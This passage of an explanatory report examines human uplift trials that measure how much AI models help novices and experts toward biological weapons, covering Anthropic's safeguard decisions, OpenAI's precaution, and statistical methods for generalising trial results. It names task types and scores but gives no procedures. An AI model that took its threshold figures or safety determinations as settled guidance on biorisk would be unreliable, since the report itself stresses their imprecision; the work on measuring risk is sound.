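| Whole project | 2% | 7.5% | 3.75 | 5.5 points |
| Trial with a supplied laboratory | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 5 points |

The trial overstates an attacker's chance of success with AI more than threefold. But it misses most of the relative uplift, because AI helped mainly with the step the researchers did for every participant.

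Providing a laboratory helps both the AI group and the control group, so it can raise the success rate while lowering the uplift. Removing safety filters helps only the AI group, which raises both the success rate and the uplift. A developer who calls a trial "conservative" should therefore say whether it is conservative about success or about uplift.

In the extreme case, a task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds and AI cannot improve the results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. It concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence about uplift either way, and that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought.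 It then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That study was apparently the eight-week trial, since the Forum is listed among its funders.

### Anthropic's trials in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic used that trial to help decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 needed.

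At the time, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Level 4 was for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. For both levels, Anthropic tried to *rule out* that a model had reached the threshold, so it had to show that the model was safe enough, and uncertainty was a reason for stronger safeguards.

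Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes the trial. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The comparison group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The two groups with a model scored 1.70 and 2.53 times as high as the comparison group. Every participant made at least one critical error.

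Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The upper figure was unreachable in this trial. With a comparison group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. (The card also gives an alternative of 0.8 in "raw uplift". If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was unreachable too.)

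Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, the limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. The small groups support that decision because they made the estimate imprecise. The card gives a margin of 13 points for both the comparison group and the Opus 4 group. Even if these margins are standard deviations, the reading that makes the result most precise, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the true ratio was above or below the limit.

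Other tests gave mixed results. On one of two long virology tasks that the model did without human help, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 0.80. On the other it scored 0.72, in the range that called for more testing. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 with ASL-2 safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's description of the Opus 4 decision as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold.

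The trial was only partly an upper-bound design. Participants had an unfiltered model with research tools, and writing a plan is easier than carrying one out. Anthropic considered written trials much weaker evidence about real attacks than practical ones, but used a similar threshold to be cautious. However, participants had only two days to work on a plan, and an attacker can spend far longer.

### A harder trial with experts

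Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a trial aimed at Level 4. Participants with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and listed 18 possible critical failures.

| Model | Average score with the model (out of 1) | Ratio to comparison group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
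| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Anthropic had registered two thresholds in advance. It would treat a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. Opus 4.5 fell just short of the first threshold and was further from the second. The company called both thresholds highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. It released Opus 4.5 with ASL-3 safeguards.

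The ratios make the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 look smaller than it was. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the extra time also helped the comparison group. The reported figures imply that this group's average score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. The gain from AI grew from about 0.22 to 0.33, but the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. If everyone had had two days, the Opus 4.5 ratio could have been above 2, although the group with the model would also have had less time. The extra time made success easier, but it may also have kept the measured uplift below the threshold.

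### Precautionary decisions in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic's decisions depended less on whether a particular score crossed a threshold. The safety policy it adopted that February puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Some of the old tests had also stopped being reassuring. Scoring below the lower thresholds on a set of six computational biology tasks would have helped to rule out danger, but Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to pass all six, according to its system card.

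Comparison with earlier models filled some of the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the model was no more capable than the company's best one. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise. The company also continued to test experts who used its models, including the biologists with doctorates whose protocols all contained a critical error.

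Anthropic (2026) summarises its latest decisions on its Transparency Hub, using two newer categories. CB-1 covers models that could substantially help people with only basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

| Model | Reason given for treating it as CB-1 |
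|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | More capable than earlier models that already had this status |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About as capable as those earlier models |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | About level with or above Sonnet 5 on four automated tests |

The company admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether *any* model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it gives new models CB-1 status based on their similarity to earlier models with that status. It tested Haiku 5.5 without human participants. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it means a CB-1 label is not a new measurement of uplift.

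For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who probed the models. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also criticises an automated test in which people and the model designed RNA sequences. By the reviewers' estimate, the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. The reviewers also want outside organisations to check the company's claims, as they already do for some other risks.

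OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a category in its safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from the same month lists no human uplift trial for OpenAI, so the two companies reached similar decisions on different evidence. In both cases, the developer added safeguards because it couldn't rule out a danger, so the decision isn't proof that the model gives attackers substantial uplift.

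### Why a null result has to be stronger

A developer can err by leaving a dangerous model without safeguards or by restricting a harmless one. If the first mistake is much worse, it makes sense to add safeguards on weak evidence of danger and to demand strong evidence of safety before leaving them out.

Suppose that before a trial there is a 20% chance that a model would double attackers' odds of success, and that the trial gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The table shows how much the trial's result should change that 20% estimate at two levels of statistical power.

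| Power of the trial | Chance of danger after a null result | Chance of danger after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 14% | 64% |
| 90% | 3% | 82% |

The first row uses the eight-week laboratory trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds. A null result from a trial with that power barely changes the estimate.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 100 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. Adding them is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. Neither null result lowers the chance that far, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the trial finds. If releasing the dangerous model is only 20 times as bad, the cut-off is about 5%, and a null result from the more powerful trial would justify leaving the safeguards out.

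Much of the disagreement about precaution is therefore about its drawbacks, and safeguards do have them. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes how Anthropic rewrote the tight biology filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable public models. Legitimate work can look like an attacker's. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. According to the same article, Anthropic had found in its own tests that the model could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". The burden on legitimate research and the risk of misuse were both real here, and it isn't obvious how to weigh one against the other.

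### The objection that every model looks dangerous

Critics can object that if researchers make every assumption in the attacker's favour, no model will ever pass. Each assumption may look modest on its own, but together they describe an attacker who doesn't exist. If a trial has five generous conditions and each doubles the success rate, the combined effect is to multiply it by 32, so a 16% success rate in the trial would correspond to only 0.5% among real attackers.

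Anthropic's recent decisions lend the objection some support. It treats models from Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, to Opus 5.5 as CB-1, so the category no longer distinguishes among its newest models.

An upper-bound trial is useful for clearing models. If participants fail under very generous conditions, researchers don't need to settle how generous each condition was. If participants succeed, the result shows only that this trial can't clear the model, and researchers should test it under more realistic conditions. This design can distinguish between models. In 2025, Anthropic's planning trial helped to clear Sonnet 4 of needing ASL-3 safeguards but could not clear Opus 4.

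Trial conditions also tend to favor participants less than the objection assumes. Participants had two days in one trial and eight weeks in another, and most worked with models that were out of date within months. A trial can make some conditions harder than they would be in practice and others easier, and the resulting errors won't necessarily cancel.

But a developer whose models keep failing a cautious test also has a reason to change the test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

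In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach and objects to the system card's presentation of the change as a clarification. He argues that the new wording covers only one bottleneck, the lack of world-class specialists, and leaves out every other way a model could help. The narrower wording may still better describe what stops people from making a novel weapon, but changing a threshold after models have come close to it requires better evidence than changing it before.

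Researchers could reduce the pressure to move thresholds by measuring how much each generous assumption contributes to the result. In a laboratory trial, for example, they could randomly assign half of each group to a stocked laboratory and have the other half order ordinary supplies and set one up. They could also give half of the AI group a model with its filters on. If 16% of AI users succeeded in a stocked laboratory but only 2% succeeded when they had to set up their own, the developer would know that much of the apparent danger depended on assuming a stocked laboratory. The developer could then use the comparison group to check whether AI had made setup any easier.

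## Calculating how large the gap could be

An experiment that varied the laboratory, the filters and the participants would measure how much each of them matters. Without such an experiment, researchers can still calculate how much AI's effect on threat actors could differ from its effect in a trial, if they state some assumptions. The methods come mostly from medicine, education and economics, where people often have to use a trial of one group to make a decision about another.

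### Reweighting

A trial's average can mislead because its mix of participants differs from the mix of threat actors. To correct for this, researchers can sort participants into types, estimate the effect of AI within each type and average the results, using each type's share among threat actors instead of its share in the trial:

*effect on threat actors = sum, over all types, of (share of threat actors of that type × effect in that type)*

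Suppose 80% of participants have no training in biology and gain 5 percentage points from AI, while the other 20% have taken some biology courses and gain 20 points. The average gain in the trial is 8 points. If 60% of threat actors have taken such courses, their average gain is 14 points.

The statistician Elizabeth Stuart and her colleagues developed weights of this kind for trials, and the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out general rules for when a result carries over to another population. According to *Causal effect on a target population* (2021), researchers need to adjust only for traits that both change the size of the effect and differ in frequency between the trial and the target population.

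Reweighting assumes that threat actors of a given type gain as much as participants of that type. This is false if AI's benefit depends on something the researchers didn't record, such as patience, or on something no participant experienced, such as fear of the police. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) adds the assumption that taking part in a trial does not itself change results. Participants who know that staff will assess their work may try harder than they would alone, which psychologists call a Hawthorne effect.

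Nobody knows what share of threat actors have taken a biology course, but in the example the average gain must lie between 5 and 20 points whatever the share is, because it is a weighted average of those two numbers. Researchers who can't agree on the share can report that range.

Imprecision is often a bigger problem. Suppose a trial of 150 people includes only 15 of a type that makes up half of all threat actors. Reweighting the trial to match threat actors gives those 15 people half of the total weight. With success rates near 50%, this raises the standard error of the average gain from about 8 percentage points to about 14, roughly the same as in an ordinary trial of 54 people.

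### Types of people absent from the trial

If a type of person is missing from the trial, there is no effect estimate for that group to reweight. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, tested several ways round this problem using a trial of text messages about sexual health. The messages offered people either a home test kit or walk-in testing at a clinic. The researchers removed all the women from the data, then tried to estimate the effect of offering kits at an invented clinic where 57% of patients were women. They could check their estimates because the original trial had included women.

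Among the men, 53% of those offered a kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered walk-in testing. Either answering the question for men only or ignoring gender led to an overestimate for the clinic as a whole, because kits helped men more than women. In the full trial, the odds ratio for women was about half that for men.

The third option combined the trial data on men with outside information about how women differ. When that information was accurate, the estimate nearly matched the full trial's, though it was less precise. When the information was wrong, this method overestimated the effect too. Zivich and colleagues point out that treating men as stand-ins for women also requires an assumption, that the difference between them is exactly zero, even though its simplicity makes it look more cautious.

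The eight-week laboratory trial has the same problem, since everyone in it was a novice. If laboratory experience changes how much AI helps, reweighting cannot produce an estimate for trained biologists. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) recommends that, when the traits that decided eligibility all matter to the outcome, the target population be limited to people who could have joined the trial. That limit would exclude some of the people governments worry about most.

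Pooling trials can help. *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) shows that each type of person then has to appear in at least one of the trials, not in all of them, so one trial could supply the novices and another the experts, though no wet-lab trial of experts seems to exist yet. Whether a type is represented also depends on traits that researchers may not have measured. *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019) says that researchers cannot test the assumption that every type is represented and must judge it from their knowledge of the subject. When it fails, they have to extrapolate with a statistical model or settle for a narrower population.

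### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski suggested starting with what can be learned from the data without assuming anything about the missing people. A success rate can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the gain among those people must lie between −100 and 100 percentage points. Combining these extremes with the measured gain gives a range that must contain the true average gain, apart from sampling error.

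In cell culture, for example, the laboratory task on which AI helped most clearly, the AI group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than the comparison group's. Suppose that 80% of threat actors resemble the participants and would gain the same amount, and that nothing is known about the other 20%. The first group contributes 0.8 × 13.6, or about 11 points. The second group's gain could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so it contributes between −20 and 20. The overall gain therefore lies between about −9 and 31 points.

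The range is always twice as wide as the unrepresented share. If researchers also assume that AI does not lower the unrepresented group's success rate, only the top half of the range remains possible.

| Share of threat actors who resemble participants | Gain with no further assumption | Gain if AI does not harm the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.6 points | 13.6 points |
| 80% | −9 to 31 | 11 to 31 |
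| 50% | −43 to 57 | 7 to 57 |
| 20% | −77 to 83 | 3 to 83 |

The 80% figure is invented. The true share might be higher for a threat model about lone novices in 2025, but it would be close to zero for one about trained teams.

*Partially Identified Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (Chan, 2016) applied the same method to a trial of a new assessment system in Indiana schools. The 56 schools that volunteered made up about 5% of those in the analysis. Without further assumptions, the system's effect on the share of schools that passed the state's English test could have been anything from −93 to 96 percentage points. Chan concludes that researchers who generalise from so small a sample must make further assumptions even to tell whether an effect is positive.

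The assumption that AI never hurts an attacker is questionable. The models in the laboratory trial often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning, and an attacker who trusted such advice could do worse than one without AI. The assumption also matters little to a government worried about large uplift, because it raises the bottom of the range but leaves the top at 31 points.

Knowing how often the missing people succeed without AI can lower the top of the range. If they are trained biologists and 90% of them can already do cell culture, AI can raise their success rate by at most 10 percentage points. If it also doesn't lower their success rate, the overall gain is between about 11 and 13 points. Researchers could measure that baseline with a study in which nobody uses AI. Chan did something similar with state records of how other schools had performed without the new system, which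 narrowed the English range by about a quarter.

Another approach is to assume a limit on how much the missing people's success rates differ from the participants'. If the two differ by at most 20 points, both with AI and without it, the overall gain in cell culture lies between about 6 and 22 points. In Chan's study, a limit of 10 points narrowed the range for mathematics to between 2 and 40 points. However, the data can't show which limit is right, and Chan warns that choosing one is difficult. A limit of 20 points would be wrong for the biologists in the previous example, whose baseline is 35 points above the participants'.

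### Adding sampling error

These ranges treat 13.6 points as the exact gain for people like the participants, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 28.1. Using the ends of that interval widens the range of −9 to 31 points to about −21 to 42. If AI doesn't harm the unrepresented fifth, the range is about −1 to 42.

Chan leaves sampling error out of the published ranges and refers readers to a method by Guido Imbens and Manski that accounts for it. Here the method gives a range of about −19 to 41. This is slightly narrower than adding the usual margin of error to both ends, because the true gain can't be near both ends at once.

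A larger trial would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. With a million participants, the range would still be 40 points wide, because none of them would belong to the missing fifth. Once a trial is moderately large, researchers can therefore learn more from a small study of a group the trial left out than from doubling the number of novices.

Even the widest of these ranges accounts only for differences between people doing the same task. No participant obtained materials in secret or carried out a whole project, so the represented share for a complete attack is zero. The worst-case range is then −100 to 100 percentage points, which includes every possible effect.

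### How different the missing people would have to be

A decision-maker may not need the whole range. If a particular gain would change the decision, researchers can calculate how large the effect on the missing people would have to be to produce it. This is a *tipping-point analysis*:

*gain needed in the missing group = (gain that would change the decision − represented share × gain in the trial) ÷ missing share*

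In his post for METR, Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift. With a fifth of threat actors unrepresented, the overall gain in cell culture would reach 15 points if that fifth gained 21 points.

| Overall gain that would change the decision | Gain needed if 20% are missing | Gain needed if 50% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 21 points | 16 points |
| 20 points | 46 points | 26 points |
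| 30 points | 96 points | 46 points |

Whether a 21-point gain is plausible depends on who the missing people are. Biologists who already succeed 90% of the time cannot gain that much. Novices who have practised with chatbots for months would have to rise from about 55% to 76%. That is an odds ratio of 2.6, compared with 1.8 among the participants, and newer models or better prompts could easily account for the difference. The participants who attended nearly every session already gained 17 points. The cell-culture result is therefore poor evidence that the overall gain is below 15 points, especially as 15 is well inside the confidence interval for the participants.

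For an overall gain of 30 points, AI would have to turn almost certain failure into almost certain success for the missing fifth of threat actors, which is hard to believe of any group doing cell culture. If half of all threat actors were missing, that half would need to gain 46 points, which is a lot but not absurd.

*Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) and *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) present more formal versions of this approach. Researchers vary an assumed difference between participants and other people of the same type and see when the conclusion changes. The calculation cannot show how large the difference is, but it gives experts a much more specific question to debate than whether a trial is "realistic".

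### Predicting an untested task

Bounds on the effect of missing people don't account for missing tasks. For a new task similar to those tested, Hong and colleagues predict a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

This prediction comes from a *hierarchical* statistical model, which treats the effects on the five tasks as draws from a common distribution. The model estimates the centre of that distribution and how widely the effects vary around it, then draws an effect for a sixth task. The prediction is uncertain because the centre is uncertain and because the sixth task's effect may be far from it. Adding participants would make the estimate of the centre more precise, but a study would need more tasks to learn how much the effects vary between them.

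The interval applies to similar novices doing similar tasks in a stocked laboratory with models from mid-2025. It does not cover experts, teams, later models or the other stages of an attack, because the data don't show how much the effect varies across users, models or stages. Researchers also chose the five tasks deliberately, so treating buying supplies in secret as a sixth draw from the same distribution would be a guess, even if the software produced an interval for it.

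Hong and colleagues chose this model by comparing how well several models predicted results left out of the fitting. A version that treated the tasks as unrelated scored almost as well (−310.8 compared with −309.0, where higher is better). The data therefore only slightly support the assumption that the tasks are related, but without it there is no basis for predicting results on a new task.

The ratio for a whole project could exceed 2.62, because gains at independent steps multiply. Five such steps with a ratio of 1.42 each would give an overall ratio of almost 6.

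Researchers could make a better prediction with several trials, because a hierarchical model could then include differences between laboratories, groups of people and generations of AI models. They cannot estimate any of these differences from a single trial.

### What forecasters expected

Where there are no data, estimates have to rely on judgement, and the laboratory trial offered a rare chance to test that judgement. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results were known, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

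| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. Chance can't explain this, since the 95% confidence interval for that group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. The forecasters' medians also imply a gain of 15 percentage points, while the interval for the actual difference has an upper limit of 6.9 points. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science as well.

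Superforecasters came closest to predicting the success rates and virologists were furthest off, though Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences noisy. The virologists were closer than the superforecasters on the risk ratio. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3 and the superforecasters' a ratio of 2, while the trial found 0.79. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices can do in eight weeks but expected AI to make less relative difference, so a good estimate of how much AI helps doesn't imply a good estimate of the baseline.

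The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold spread. Those who had best predicted how novices would do in the laboratory trial gave a median of 0.18%, which isn't very different from the overall median.

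Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the comparison group succeeded, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate of 0.3%. The risk rises less than the fivefold difference in success rates partly because the definition includes accidents in professional laboratories, which would happen whether or not novices had chatbots. If accidents made up half of the original estimate, the rest of the risk would have risen by a factor of almost four.

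The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were actually repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters agreed closely, but even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a trial with 77 people in the AI group could easily produce a success rate anywhere from 1% to 13%.

### Risk models built on expert estimates

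Righetti's model of lone attackers is a *quantitative risk model*, which divides the path to harm into factors and multiplies them. In some of these models, experts estimate a range for each factor that researchers can't measure. A computer then draws one value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimated risk is, given the experts' ranges.

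Uncertainty grows quickly as a model multiplies more factors together. Suppose a model has four factors, and the experts' 90% range for each runs from a third of their best estimate to three times it. If the errors are independent and symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product runs from a ninth of the best estimate to nine times it. If the experts err in the same direction on every factor, the product could be off by a factor of 81 even though no single estimate is off by more than a factor of three.

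Even these ranges may be too narrow, judging by the forecasts of the laboratory trial. Success in the laboratory is one of the few factors in such a model that anyone has checked, and the median forecast was five times too high. Nobody has checked estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, and there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate. Dividing every expert estimate by five would be unwise, though, because one trial can't establish which way experts usually err, and Parry and colleagues note that AI models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

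Similar trial results can also lead to very different risk estimates, depending on the assumptions made about the remaining factors. In Righetti's model, a laboratory gain of 10 points, together with better attack plans, raised the annual probability of an epidemic about sevenfold. In the survey, a gain of 20 points roughly doubled the probability of a large outbreak. The two estimates use different definitions of harm, and Righetti assumed that AI would also encourage more people to try. Still, a government could reach opposite decisions depending on which estimate it used.

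The models are most useful for showing which factors experts disagree about. If two experts' totals differ by a factor of 50, another laboratory trial might narrow the gap when nearly all of it comes from how many novices can do the work, but not when it comes from the share of capable people who would try. Researchers can also replace experts' estimates with measurements, one factor at a time. In simulations by Zivich and colleagues, combining trial data with outside information worked well unless that information was grossly wrong, as the survey shows it sometimes is.

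### Calibrating benchmarks against trials

The regular trials that Righetti proposes would also show how well benchmark scores predict uplift. Researchers would plot each tested model's score against the uplift it gave people, fit a line to the points and use it to predict the next model's uplift.

Righetti doesn't specify how many trials this would take, but the standard formula for predicting from a straight line gives a rough answer. Suppose the tested models' scores are evenly spaced and the next model scores one step higher. The table shows the margin around the prediction that has a 95% chance of containing the uplift measured in the next model's trial, if results typically scatter around the line by 5 or 8 points.

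| Models already tested in trials | Scatter of 5 points | Scatter of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±116 points | ±186 points |
| 4 | ±34 | ±54 |
| 6 | ±19 | ±30 |
| 10 | ±14 | ±22 |
| 20 | ±12 | ±19 |

With only three data points, the prediction is useless because researchers can hardly tell how much results scatter. It improves a lot up to about six models and slowly after that. The cell-culture result had a standard error of about 8 points, so the right-hand column is realistic for trials of that size even if benchmark scores track uplift perfectly. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 200 people in each group.

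At two trials a year with one model each, testing ten models would take five years. Testing several models in each trial would be faster, and METR notes that adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. But each model needs enough participants of its own for a precise estimate. Models in the same trial also share a comparison group, so if that group happens to do badly, all the models look better than they are.

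So far the graph has no clean points, because participants in the 2025 trial could switch between models from three companies, and those models had different benchmark scores. The line may also not be straight. A model might give novices little help until its advice is reliable enough to follow, and a great deal after that. A line fitted to weak models would then underestimate the next model's uplift. And once several models score close to 100% on a benchmark, their scores can't distinguish a model that gives modest uplift from one that gives much more.

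A developer might only want to know that models below a certain score don't give large uplift, but even this is harder to establish than it sounds. If ten models below the score all gave little uplift, the share of such models that give large uplift could still be as high as 26%, assuming the ten were typical. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 models without an exception, or about 30 years at two models a year. Long before then, the scores could help researchers choose which models to put in the next trial.
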